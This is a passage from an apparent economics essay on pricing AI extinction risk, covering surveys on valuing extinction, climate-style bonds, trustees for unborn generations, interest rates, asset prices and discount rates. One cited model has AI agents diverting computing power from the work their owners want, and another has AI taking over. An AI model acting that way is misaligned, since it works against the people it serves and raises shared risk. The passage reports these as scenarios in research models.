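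*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested how much people care about losing the future itself. The researchers adapted Parfit's comparison of peace and two wars, asking people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was worse, the one from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead or the one from 80 per cent dead to extinction. Choosing the second, as Parfit did, suggests more concern for the lost future than for the immediate deaths.

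The main experiment had 1,251 British participants, and a repeat had 855 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version of the question.

| Version of the question | British people who thought the step to 100% was worse | Americans who thought so |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
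| Catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| As in the first row, with a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| As in the first row, with a long and very happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

The question about sterility comes closest to isolating the unborn, since nobody dies early, but most people in both countries still thought the first step was worse. The American figure was not reliably different from that in the top row. The reminder had a larger effect, roughly doubling the share who thought extinction was uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and often don't think about the long term unless prompted. The question was also put to a group of 71 people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause. Of those who saw the unprompted version and ranked the outcomes as expected,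 86 per cent thought the second step was worse.

Participants gave up nothing by giving these answers, and a bargain depends on what people would give up. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, came closer to measuring that in surveys from 2022 to 2024. When they asked 185 Americans about extinction alone, the median answer was that the world should spend 11 per cent of its income on reducing the risk. When 251 others ranked it against seven everyday issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

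Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. The median person in one group thought extinction would need to be 20 per cent likely this century to deserve top priority. A second group first considered a risk to a city of a million people, and their median answer was 9.5 per cent. But the second group gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the first did. Altruism probably adds something to the living's 6, but it would have to add more than 4, and these results give little reason to expect that much.

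### Borrowing from the survivors

Suppose the living borrow 5 and leave the survivors to repay it. Adding their own 6 gives them 11, enough to buy off the developer. If the developer accepts 10, the living contribute 5 of their own money for something worth 6 to them. The survivors repay 5 plus interest for something worth 30, so everyone gains.

Broome and Foley propose much the same for the climate. A World Climate Bank would sell very long-term bonds to pay for clean energy and compensate people who lose from the switch, including the owners of fossil fuels. The bonds would draw money away from ordinary investment, so later generations would inherit fewer roads and a cleaner atmosphere. Broome and Foley would compensate emitters, though they don't think emitters deserve it, because decades of climate talks have shown that governments will not accept a sacrifice. Paying a developer 10 not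 to endanger everyone would also be unjust, but might be worth doing for the same reason.

The plan still needs lenders who are alive now. Broome and Foley stress that governments borrow from their contemporaries, not literally from the future, and that future governments repay future people. Buyers of a long-term bond must therefore believe that the borrower will last. In bond markets, fifty years counts as long-term, but Broome and Foley have something like three hundred in mind.

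A lender who saw a 10 per cent chance that nobody would be left to repay might want the survivors to owe about 5.6 instead of 5. The survivors could easily afford that out of 30. But each lender would benefit from the extra safety whether or not they bought the bonds, so the bonds would have to pay as well as any other investment. Lenders might also worry that survivors would refuse to repay a debt for preventing a disaster they never saw. Leigh makes a related point about politics, where successful prevention is hard to demonstrate because nothing happens.

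A more basic problem is that nothing requires the living to spend the loan on preventing the release. If they borrow 5 and pay off the developer, they end up 1 ahead, but if they spend the 5 on themselves and allow the release, they end up 5 ahead. They would pay the developer only if they cared about their descendants or if a rule stopped them from spending the money on anything else.

In Barro's model, public debt can do little to help. Parents who already leave money to their children can pay for prevention by leaving less, so their 6 already includes whatever they are willing to take from their descendants. Debt adds something only when parents want to take more from their children than they can by leaving them nothing, and those parents are the most likely to spend the loan on themselves.

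Critics also dispute Broome and Foley's claim that nobody has to make a sacrifice. Lawlor, writing in *Ethics, Policy and Environment*, argues that the claim rests on questionable assumptions and that acting on it could harm both present and future people. Arrhenius, in *A world climate bank a response*, objects that even generous resources might be spread so thinly over a large population that people would have bad lives.

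The objection is especially serious for extinction. Broome proposes a weaker test of efficiency for cases where the population changes. A change passes if it makes someone alive today better off and nobody alive today worse off, and if it leaves future people, whoever and however many they are, resources at least as good as before. If the alternative is extinction, the baseline for future people is no resources, so borrowing 5 to prevent it passes the test, but so does borrowing so much that the survivors live in misery.

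### A trustee for the unborn

A government could instead appoint a trustee to bargain for the unborn. If the trustee's job is to make offers, it needs money, which can come only from the living or from lenders. Living people willing to give it the missing 4 could have offered the developer 10 themselves, and a trustee that borrows faces the same lenders as before.

A trustee with a veto needs no money, because the developer would have to buy its consent, and a gain of 10 cannot cover a loss of 36. The trustee does not need to know that the unborn would pay exactly 30, because any figure above 4 justifies refusing.

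Even when the trustee ought to approve a release, it can't compensate those who would lose from it. If a release were worth 50 to the developer, the developer could pay the living 6 and the unborn 30 and still come out ahead. The trustee could charge the 30 for the risk and put it in a fund for later generations. But if the system killed everyone, nobody would be left to receive the money, and if it did not, the fund would go to people who had not been harmed.

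The trustee's authority would also come from the living. Some governments have created commissioners or guardians for future generations by law, and a later parliament can abolish them. The developer could lobby that parliament to remove the trustee or its veto, and the unborn could not lobby against this.

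## What interest rates and asset prices register about extinction

Markets sometimes serve people not yet born even when no trustee acts for them, as when resale prices lead Broome's forester to grow redwoods for future buyers. Extinction risk also affects prices, most directly the interest rate, but only through what living traders have at stake. If it instead made borrowing more expensive or shares cheaper in proportion to everything humanity stands to lose, prices might lead AI developers to take future generations into account.

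### How a saver's choice sets the interest rate

Someone with $100 can spend it now or lend it for a year. She is a little impatient and counts welfare next year 1 per cent less than welfare today, so she wants about $101 back. She also expects to consume 2 per cent more by then, and an extra dollar means less to a richer person. The curvature, η, measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises. With η at 1, consuming 2 per cent more makes the extra dollar worth about 2 per cent less, so she needs about $103. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that humanity ends before the loan falls due, she needs about $104, because she would then collect nothing.

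In symbols, she is indifferent between spending and lending when

u′(c₀) = (1 + r) · (1 − δ) · (1 − h) · u′(c₁)

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), c₀ and c₁ are her consumption this year and next, and u′(c) is the welfare she gets from one more dollar when she consumes c. If u′(c) = c^(−η) and consumption grows at rate g, then for small rates this reduces to

r = δ + ηg + h

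With δ at 1 per cent, η at 1 and g at 2 per cent, the interest rate is 3 per cent. An extinction hazard h of 1 per cent a year raises it to 4 per cent. If borrowers still offered 3 per cent, savers would prefer to spend their money, so borrowers would have to offer more.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses the same formula but includes h in the saver's impatience. It finds that a higher risk of death raises the real rate in every class of model it considers, including those in which people cannot borrow freely.

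### Why the number of later lives makes no difference

A 1 per cent chance of extinction next year raises the interest rate from 3 to 4 per cent, whether extinction would prevent trillions of later lives or, because everyone alive is infertile, none. A saver is comparing a dollar today with a dollar next year, and the only thing about extinction that matters to this comparison is how likely it is to stop her spending next year's dollar.

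This holds even if she cares about her descendants as much as the parents in Barro's model do. She may save more for their sake, which lowers the rate she would ask for without the hazard. But money left to children helps them only if they live, so a 1 per cent hazard still adds a percentage point to that rate. She might regard the loss of trillions of descendants as a catastrophe beyond comparison and gladly pay to reduce h, but lending money to the government for a year doesn't reduce it.

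Shares react more strongly than one-year loans because they are claims on dividends far into the future. A share that pays $1 a year, growing at 2 per cent, is worth 1 ÷ (0.03 − 0.02) = $100 at a rate of 3 per cent, and $50 at 4 per cent. The lost $50 is the value of dividends that shareholders no longer expect to collect. Halving the value of every company may be a strong deterrent, but the size of that loss also doesn't depend on whether anyone would have been born later.

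The fall also does little to deter the company that causes it, because each company's owners bear only their own share. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a milder version of this problem, in which AI agents divert computing power from the work their owners want. Diverting more makes it more likely that a common loss will destroy part of the economy's output. Investors account for this loss when they value AI capacity, but each treats its probability as unaffected by their own investment. With a single industry, they can build too much AI, although in an example with two industries they build too little in one of them. Everyone in the model survives the loss, so the model leaves out the unborn.

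### No security pays out after extinction

People buy fire insurance because money is useful after a fire, and what they pay depends on the odds of a fire and how badly they would need the money. No such contract can exist for extinction. A security that paid $1 million to each holder when humanity died out would be worthless to its buyers, and anyone could issue it without risk.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, put this formally. The price of any asset is

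V = E[M · Y]

where Y is what the asset pays in a given future and M is the value that investors put today on a dollar in that future. If people do not value payouts after their own extinction, M is 0 there. Extinction then contributes nothing to the price, however large Y is and however many lives are lost.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper that AI agents wrote almost entirely from Chen's outline, models investors who buy AI shares as partial insurance against AI taking their income. If the chance of such an upheaval is 1 per cent each year, AI shares cost about twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do. This premium shrinks as an upheaval becomes more likely to end in extinction, because the insurance is useful only to survivors. The model sets consumption after extinction to zero, which its welfare formula treats as infinitely bad, yet share prices are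 still finite. In a preface he wrote himself, Chen says it would be cleaner to leave this consumption undefined.

Two people can still bet on human extinction if the pessimist is paid first. The optimist hands over $100 today, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity still exists. This is a loan at a higher interest rate. Ignoring ordinary interest, a pessimist who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction within that time breaks even at a repayment of about $111. That figure reflects how likely the pessimist thinks extinction is, but it would be the same whether extinction meant the loss of 8 billion lives or trillions.

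### The missing trades between generations

In 1958, Paul Samuelson described how markets leave out some trades with people not yet born. His paper, *An Exact Consumption-Loan Model of Interest with or without the Social Contrivance of Money*, was the origin of overlapping-generations models. Suppose everyone lives for two periods, gets 8 loaves of bread when young and 2 when old, and cannot store bread. With η at 1 and no impatience, a young person would give up bread now at a rate of four loaves for one more in old age. But they have no one to trade with, because today's old will die before they could repay, the other young people also want to lend, and the people who will have bread to spare next period have not been born.

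If each young person gave 3 loaves to someone old, everyone would eat 5 loaves in each period and be better off. A pension scheme or money can make this happen, but private loans cannot. With money, the old buy bread from the young with coins, and the young keep the coins to buy bread from the next generation.

Karl Shell's *Notes on the Economics of Infinity* (1971) showed that the absence of the unborn is not the whole explanation. Shell imagined all generations meeting before the start of time to trade in a single market, and found that they could still end up with 8 loaves and 2. The gift of 3 loaves makes everyone better off only because the line of generations never ends, so everyone who gives is later repaid by somebody younger.

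If there were a known last generation, its young would give up 3 loaves for nothing. They would refuse, their parents would foresee this and refuse too, and so on back to the first generation, so the scheme would never start. A 1 per cent chance that each generation is the last would barely affect it, since most people would accept a small risk of not being repaid. The risk of extinction again matters only as a risk of non-payment. Shell's imaginary market would not help protect the unborn from extinction either, because he takes as given who will exist, and extinction would change that.

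Future people do affect the interest rate in one way. In the overlapping-generations model that Chow and colleagues describe, the rate includes a term that depends on population growth, because new workers make existing machines and buildings more productive. That term reflects how useful the new workers are to investors and doesn't depend on how good their lives are.

### What buyers pay for the year 2126

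People pay for things that lie centuries ahead, which might look like concern for whoever will be alive then. *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2014) provides the best evidence. In England, Wales and Singapore, buyers can own a home permanently, as a freehold, or for 99 to 999 years, as a leasehold, after which it returns to the freeholder. The difference in price between a freehold and a 100-year lease on otherwise identical homes is what people pay today for the use of the home from year 100 onwards.

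Giglio and colleagues compared home sale prices in England and Wales from 2004 to 2013 and in Singapore from 1995 to 2013, adjusting for location, size and other features. Leases of 100 years sold for 10 to 15 per cent less than freeholds, and leases of 125 to 150 years for 5 to 8 per cent less. Leases with more than 700 years left cost the same as freeholds, so buyers do not seem to dislike leases as such. Rents were also the same for both, which suggests that the leasehold homes were no worse to live in.

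If rents grow at a yearly rate k and buyers discount them at a constant rate r, a lease of T years should sell below the freehold by a fraction

gap = e^(−(r − k)T)

Housing has historically returned 7 to 9 per cent a year. Even with a discount rate of 6.5 per cent and rents growing at 2 per cent, the gap for a 100-year lease should be only about 1 per cent. With rents growing at a more realistic 0.5 per cent, a gap of 12 per cent implies a discount rate of about 2.6 per cent. Giglio and colleagues conclude that people discount payments more than 100 years away at less than 2.6 per cent.

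A buyer with no interest in the people of 2126 would pay these prices too. Suppose she pays £500,000 for a freehold when a 100-year lease on the same home costs £440,000. After twenty years the lease would have 80 years left, and by the same formula the freehold would be worth about £101,000 more than the lease. Her extra £60,000 would have earned 2.6 per cent a year, and she could collect that gain by selling the house in her lifetime. The next buyer could do the same. Each of them would hold the right to charge rent to whoever lives there in 2126. A childless buyer would pay just as much for the house as one who planned to leave it to her grandchildren.

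The low rate limits how much extinction risk these buyers can have expected. As long as no other component of the rate was negative, they expected a hazard below 2.6 per cent a year. A hazard of 1 per cent a year would leave only a 37 per cent chance that anyone was around to pay rent in year 100. The sales end in 2013, before most people had heard of any danger from AI.

### Do bond prices reflect AI risk?

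Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a 2023 paper, since revised, that advanced AI would raise real interest rates whether it went well or badly. If it made the economy grow by 30 per cent a year, the formula with δ at 1 per cent and η at 1 would give a rate of 31 per cent. If it threatened extinction, h would rise, and so would the rate. But the 30-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, and in late 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of minus 2.4 per cent. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly wrong.

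"Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" has much better evidence for growth than for extinction. Across many countries, the paper finds that real rates are higher when people expect faster growth. It finds essentially no direct evidence for extinction, so it relies on how individuals behave when their own lives are at risk. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they do not show that a danger shared by everyone would move the bond market.

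In a paper last revised in July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi studied how yields on US government bonds moved around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures. They added up the daily changes in yield from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. To see whether chance could explain the result, they repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

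Bond yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. They fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put general AI sooner, and did not change significantly around the other 13. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the pooled result was significant for a window of 15 days either side of a release, but not for the full window of 30 days either side. The windows also overlap heavily, especially in 2025. Still, the result held when Andrews and Farboodi left out any single release or controlled for other economic news.

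If news of faster AI made investors expect either explosive growth or doom, yields should have risen, but they fell. In the simplest model Andrews and Farboodi consider, with η at 2, this means the average release lowered investors' expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the yearly probability they assigned to an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some of each. The second number is twice the first because the model multiplies growth by η. Either change would lower yields by the same amount, so we can't tell from yields alone which occurred. "Extreme outcome" also covers both extinction and an economy so rich that money no longer matters, since an extra dollar would be worthless in either. A fall in this probability could therefore mean that investors became less worried about extinction or less hopeful about extreme wealth.

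A change in the probability of extreme outcomes cannot explain the whole fall in yields. Ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds both become worthless in such outcomes, so the change should move their prices in the same proportion. Yet the ratio between the two prices shifted at longer maturities, though the shift was only marginally significant at many of them. The effect is also suspiciously large. Over 30 releases, it would add up to a drop of 2.93 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. Investors would have had to start in 2022 with a yearly probability of at least 2.93 percent, or about a one-in-four chance within ten years, and then lower their estimate as AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi call their numbers surprisingly large and turn to other explanations.

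In a model Caleb Maresca built in 2026, AI makes the economy grow but shifts wealth towards people who own shares. Savers who hold safe bonds expect to be poorer, so they save more and push yields down. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca 2025) had found that rates would rise substantially if people's wealth when AI arrived decided how much automated labour they controlled. Blockworks, a financial news site, gives his earlier forecast as 16 per cent and quotes his remark that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

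Two other explanations for the fall in yields are that AI enriches people who save most of what they gain, and that faster growth makes US government debt safer. The price of insurance against a US default did not fall in step with yields, which is some evidence against the second explanation. Andrews and Farboodi also cite a follow-up by Daniel Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), in which yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that the data cannot settle what investors expect it to do.

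Most of this dispute is about growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not one thing, which is also a doubt about ηg. Chow and colleagues accept that faster growth need not raise the rate, because new kinds of goods could keep an extra dollar valuable to people who are already rich. They maintain that the prospect of extinction would still raise it.

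### Would people facing doom borrow and spend?

The rate rises with h only if people who fear extinction save less. A reader of the original post doubted that they would. Savings make no difference if the world ends, so it seems sensible to plan for the world surviving, in which case heavy borrowing leaves people poorer. This argument overlooks the enjoyment people get from spending before the end. But another participant's example shows why people might still not save less.

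A woman has $5 million to last her 50 years and plans to spend $100,000 a year. She then learns of a 50 per cent chance that the world will end in five years. With η at 1 and no interest, her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and, if she survives, $91,000 a year after that. Switching to this plan is worth as much to her as having about 3 per cent more to spend every year. That is a small gain for such a large risk, and it would be far smaller at a hazard of 1 per cent a year. Interest on borrowed money, or inertia, could easily outweigh it.

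Professional traders have stronger incentives to act, and Chow and colleagues point out that anyone who thinks investors underestimate AI can bet on rising rates. A trader who expects explosive growth can hold that bet until the growth arrives, but one who expects extinction can profit only if other investors become frightened early enough for the trader to sell and spend the money.

### Reading a long-term rate

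Suppose, even so, that bond prices reflected investors' fears perfectly. Spreading the chance of extinction evenly over 30 years gives the following effects.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Rise in the interest rate (percentage points) | Expected deaths among 8 billion living people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 80 million |
| 10% | 0.35 | 800 million |
| 50% | 2.3 | 4 billion |
| 90% | 7.7 | 7.2 billion |

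A long-term real interest rate of 1.6 per cent would be hard to explain if investors thought extinction within 30 years was more likely than not. But they could easily believe there was a 10 per cent chance, which would add only about a third of a percentage point to the rate. That is much less than the rise during 2022 alone, when the US 10-year real rate went from below minus 1 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Fear of disasters that leave survivors has the opposite effect, because it makes people save more, which lowers the rate. If investors feared both kinds of disaster, the rate might barely change.

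A high rate would be no easier to interpret. A rise from 3 to 4 per cent could come from an extinction hazard of 1 per cent a year, growth of 3 per cent instead of 2, or greater impatience. Only the first concerns extinction, and a government that used the new rate in its own calculations could make a serious mistake. A benefit of $1 million in 30 years is worth about $412,000 today at 3 per cent and about $308,000 at 4 per cent. The lower figure makes sense for a bridge, which would have no value if people were extinct. But if the government applied the higher rate to work that would remove the hazard, an increase in the danger would make prevention look less worthwhile.

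## How discount rates shrink distant generations

Raising the discount rate from 3 to 4 per cent cuts the present value of a benefit due in 30 years by a quarter and that of a benefit due in 300 years by about 94 per cent. Because discounting compounds, a rate that works well enough for bridges can produce extreme results when applied to people living centuries from now.

### The weight of one life

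At a yearly discount rate r, something that happens t years from now has a weight of

1 / (1 + r)^t

compared with the same thing today. Applied to a single human life, the formula gives these weights:

| Years from now | At 1% | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.052 | 0.0076 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.0027 | 0.000058 |
| 500 | 0.0069 | 0.00000038 | 0.000000000025 |

At an annual discount rate of 3 per cent, a life 100 years from now counts for about a nineteenth of a life today. The weight halves roughly every 23 years, so a life 500 years from now counts for about 4 ten-millionths of a life today. At 5 per cent, 8 billion lives 500 years from now together count for about a fifth of one life today.

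In the Australian Treasury's lecture, Andrew Leigh applied discount rates to the past. At 5 per cent, Christopher Columbus is worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. He died in 1506, and over 520 years that rate compounds to a factor of about 100 billion, or some 13 times the present population. At 3 per cent he would count for about 4.7 million people, and at 1 per cent for about 177. The problem remains even if the rate applies only to the future, as an economist might reply, because an adviser using 5 per cent in 1506 would have given everyone now alive less combined weight than Columbus. Leigh thinks rates of 3 to 5 per cent make sense for income but are poorly suited to weighing the survival of later generations.

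### An endless future in years of today's welfare

Suppose humanity lasts for ever, with constant population and constant welfare. Each future year then differs from this one only in its weight, and the weights add up to a finite number:

1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + 1/(1 + r)³ + … = 1/r

In a savings account at 3 per cent interest, $33.33 earns $1 a year for ever, so an endless series of yearly dollars is worth $33.33 today. If we discount welfare at the same rate, an endless human future is worth about 33 years of today's welfare.

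| Discount rate | Whole future | Part after year 100 | Part after year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 8 weeks | Under a trillionth of a second |
| 3% | 33 years | 1.7 years | 0.15 thousandths of a second |
| 1% | 100 years | 37 years | 1.7 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 905 years | 368 years |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, it makes no practical difference whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion, because the extra 999,999,000 years are together worth less than a tenth of a second of today's welfare. At 0.1 per cent, they are worth 368 years of today's welfare, more than a third of the total.

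In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, damage that begins in 500 years and lasts a billion years counts as less bad than a single year of the same damage today. Discounted at that rate, the billion years add up to about 100 years of damage, and the 500-year delay multiplies this by 0.0069, which leaves about eight months. At half a per cent, the same damage would count for more than 16 years.

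Growiec and Prettner show what this can do to a decision about AI. Their planner chooses between two futures. In one, people stay in control and consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year for ever. In the other, AI takes over, consumption grows by 30 per cent a year, and everyone dies on a known date. With the curvature η at 1.5, the planner accepts the second future if extinction is at least this far away:

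| Discount rate on welfare | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 613 years |
| 3% | 196 years |
| 5% | 118 years |

At a 3 per cent discount rate, the same planner would still refuse any risk of immediate extinction above about 0.28 per cent. With this curvature, people soon have nearly all the welfare that consumption can provide, so faster growth adds only about 0.3 per cent to the value of the future. But at this discount rate, everything after year 196 is also worth only about 0.3 per cent, so the planner will give it up for faster growth.

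### A growing population

If population grows at a yearly rate n, each later year has more people, which counteracts its lower weight. For a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, the effective discount rate falls to r − n, as Growiec and Prettner note. A planner who cares only about average welfare still uses r. For the first planner, the whole future is worth about 1/(r − n) years. With r at 3 per cent, that is 50 years if population grows by 1 per cent a year, 100 years if it grows by 2 per cent, and 1,000 years if it grows by 2.9 per cent. At 3 per cent growth, every year counts equally and the sum is infinite. With faster growth, later years count for more than earlier ones.

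No population can grow like that forever. At 1 per cent a year, 8 billion people would outnumber the atoms in the Earth within 10,000 years. How much this matters depends on the discount rate. If population grows by 1 per cent a year for 200 years and then levels off, the future is worth about 50 years at a 3 per cent rate, almost the same as if growth never stopped. At a 1 per cent rate it is worth 300 years, or 2,100 years if growth lasts 2,000 years instead. Anyone who uses a low rate therefore has to estimate when growth will end.

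Infinite sums also lead to strange recommendations. When Growiec and Prettner set η at 0.7, welfare rises without limit as people get richer. Growth of 30 per cent then raises welfare by about 9 per cent a year, which is higher than any discount rate they try, so the AI future has infinite value. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the ordinary future has finite value, so the planner would accept any chance of immediate extinction short of certainty. At 0.2 per cent, the ordinary future has infinite value too. The planner then refuses any deal that ends in certain extinction, even if extinction is a million years away. If the danger is instead a chance of immediate extinction, the planner cannot compare the two futures.

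### Gambles that do not depend on the rate

Some choices come out the same at every discount rate. Suppose humanity has probability s of surviving the arrival of a technology that would then multiply all future welfare by k. If the future is worth V without the technology, the gamble is worth s × k × V, which is more than V whenever s is greater than 1/k. Only V depends on the discount rate, so the rate doesn't affect the choice. Ord derives this from a result of Charles Jones and shows that it also holds for discount rates that change over time. If the technology doubled welfare, the gamble would be worth taking at any risk of extinction below 50 per cent. If it multiplied welfare by ten, the limit would be 90 per cent, which Ord finds a little disconcerting. He adds that a gamble that is better than never having the technology can still be worse than other options, and that a slower route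 to the same technology might be much safer.

Once waiting is an option, the discount rate matters again. Suppose the technology doubles welfare but has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction if the planner releases it now, and a 1 per cent chance if the planner waits ten years. If V is the discounted value of future welfare without the technology, releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times V. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, waiting is worth about 1.73 times V, so the planner releases it now. At 1 per cent, waiting is worth about 1.89 times V, so the planner waits. The choice switches at a rate of about 2 per cent.

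### Discounting money and discounting existence

Much of the discount rate that economists use for money usually comes from the term ηg. The saver with $100 asked for 3 per cent, of which one percentage point was pure time preference, δ. The other two were ηg, which she included only because she expected to be richer.

After a century of 2 per cent growth, someone will consume about 7.2 times as much as a person today. If η is 1, an extra dollar will do them only 14 per cent as much good, which is a reason to spend it on someone poorer. This doesn't justify counting their life as 14 per cent of a life, because if they never exist, everything they would have enjoyed is lost, and that is worth far more than the benefit of one extra dollar.

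Growth makes her existence worth more. Growiec and Prettner set welfare at zero for someone with barely enough to survive. If people today consume ten times that minimum and η is 1, a year of life now contains ln 10 (about 2.3) units of welfare, while a year of hers contains ln 72 (about 4.3).

A government can act against its own values if it discounts future deaths at the rate it uses for money instead of at δ, its rate of pure time preference. Suppose a leaking waste store will kill 100 people in 100 years unless the government repairs it, and the same money could save 10 people today. At a money rate of 3 per cent, the 100 later deaths count as 5.2, so the government saves the 10. But if its δ is 1 per cent, the later deaths should count as 37, and it should have repaired the store. The money rate is higher because people are expected to be richer in the future, which is not a reason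 to give their deaths less weight.

An analyst can still use 3 per cent and get the right answer if the value of a statistical life rises with income. A value that starts at $10 million and grows by 2 per cent a year reaches about $72 million after a century, which is worth $3.8 million today when discounted at 3 per cent. Discounting a fixed $10 million at 1 per cent gives almost the same result, $3.7 million. An analyst who wrongly keeps the value at $10 million and discounts it at 3 per cent gets only $520,000.

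Some economists defend a single rate by pointing to other uses of the money. If saving one life today costs $10 million, that sum invested at 3 per cent would grow to $192 million in a century and could save 19 people, as long as the cost of saving a life stayed the same. This is a good reason to compare a project with other investments, but it doesn't make later deaths matter less. The argument works only because all 19 later lives count in full. It also depends on people being alive to spend the money, so it cannot justify delaying work to prevent extinction.

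In *Discounting for climate change*, Hilary Greaves describes two further limits of the usual framework. It takes the size of the future population as given, so it can't be used to decide how much it matters whether those people exist. Its formula for the discount rate on money also holds only for small changes in consumption. Greaves thinks the changes involved in global climate policy are already too large for it, and extinction is a much larger change. Using the formula to price the loss of everything a person consumes would value even the food they need to survive as if it were the least important thing they bought.

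Even for money, ηg is unreliable over centuries. Tarsney's *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change* (2017) objects that ηg uses the passage of time as a proxy for rising wealth. Growth of 2 per cent a year for 500 years would make later people about 20,000 times richer than people today. If they turned out poorer, ηg would be negative and an extra dollar would do them more good than it would do people today.

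### Using only δ and h

Without ηg, the only reasons left to give a later life less weight are pure time preference, δ, and the extinction hazard, h, since people in 2226 may never exist whatever anyone does today. Greaves lists the components that three economists used in their work on climate change, so we can remove ηg from each rate and see what difference it makes.

| Economist | Rate for money | Rate without ηg | 8 billion people in 200 years, at the money rate | The same people without ηg |
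|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Stern (2007) | 1.4% | 0.1% | 500 million | 6.6 billion |
| William Nordhaus (2008) | 5% | 1% | 460,000 | 1.1 billion |
| Martin Weitzman (2007) | 6% | 2% | 69,000 | 150 million |

All three chose their money rates to weigh the costs of climate change, so the fourth column shows what would happen if someone applied those rates to people. With Nordhaus's figures, that mistake would understate the weight of people in 2226 by a factor of about 2,400. Stern and Nordhaus differ by a factor of about 1,000 in how they value a dollar 200 years from now, but only by a factor of six in how they would value a life then.

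Stern sets δ at zero, so his 0.1 per cent is entirely h, an assumed one-in-a-thousand chance each year that humanity dies out for reasons unrelated to the climate. At that hazard, a life in 500 years has a weight of 0.61, which is the probability that humanity survives that long. The weights for all future years sum to 1/h, which is the expected number of years humanity has left, here 1,000.

When a project would reduce the hazard, h should include only the dangers that remain with or without it. Suppose AI adds 0.1 per cent a year to a background hazard of 0.1 per cent, and a government can remove the AI hazard. If δ is zero, removing it doubles the value of the future, from 500 years of today's welfare to 1,000. If δ is 1 per cent, the value rises by 9 per cent, from 83 years to 91. If δ is 3 per cent, it rises by about 3 per cent, from 31 years to 32.

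## Whether the welfare of later generations should be discounted

The value of removing an AI hazard depends heavily on δ, so a government that wants to price the risk has to decide whether it may give welfare less weight solely because it comes later.

### The case for zero

Sidgwick, Pigou and the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey all thought that the welfare of later generations should not be discounted. Pigou attributed discounting to a defect in people's foresight that makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. Ramsey, in a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, called the practice "ethically indefensible". Both appealed to impartiality. As Greaves puts it, curing someone's headache has the same value in any year, if the person and the circumstances are otherwise the same.

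Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit compared time with distance in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), arguing that nobody thinks a missile's victims matter less the farther it flies. Like Tarsney, they objected to using time as a proxy for other things, such as later people's wealth or the unreliability of forecasts.

Cowen also argued that a positive δ can conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose a frozen embryo can become a woman named Sarah either now, with a lifetime welfare of 80, or in a century, with 81, and nobody else is affected. The Pareto principle favours the later life because Sarah is better off. But a δ of 1 per cent reduces the value of that life to about 30, which makes the earlier life rank higher.

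A third argument, which Broome has also made, is that discounting leads to predictable regret. A government might have to choose between saving 10 people in 100 years and saving 20 people in 200 years. At a δ of 1 per cent a year, the 10 count as 3.7 and the 20 as 2.7, so it saves the 10. Officials in year 200 who do not discount the past will wish it had saved the 20, and the government can foresee this today. Greaves thinks this is less serious than choosing a plan that the government expects it will try to reverse halfway through.

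### Arrow and the two-thirds savings rate

The economist Kenneth Arrow accepted a duty to treat all generations equally but doubted that any generation must sacrifice itself completely to fulfill it. If an investment benefits every later generation forever, even tiny gains can add up to more than a large loss today.

Suppose every $100 of capital produces $5 a year, and society saves a share s of what it produces. Capital and consumption then grow at a rate g = s × r, where r is the 5 per cent return. On the best plan, r equals δ + ηg, so

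s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

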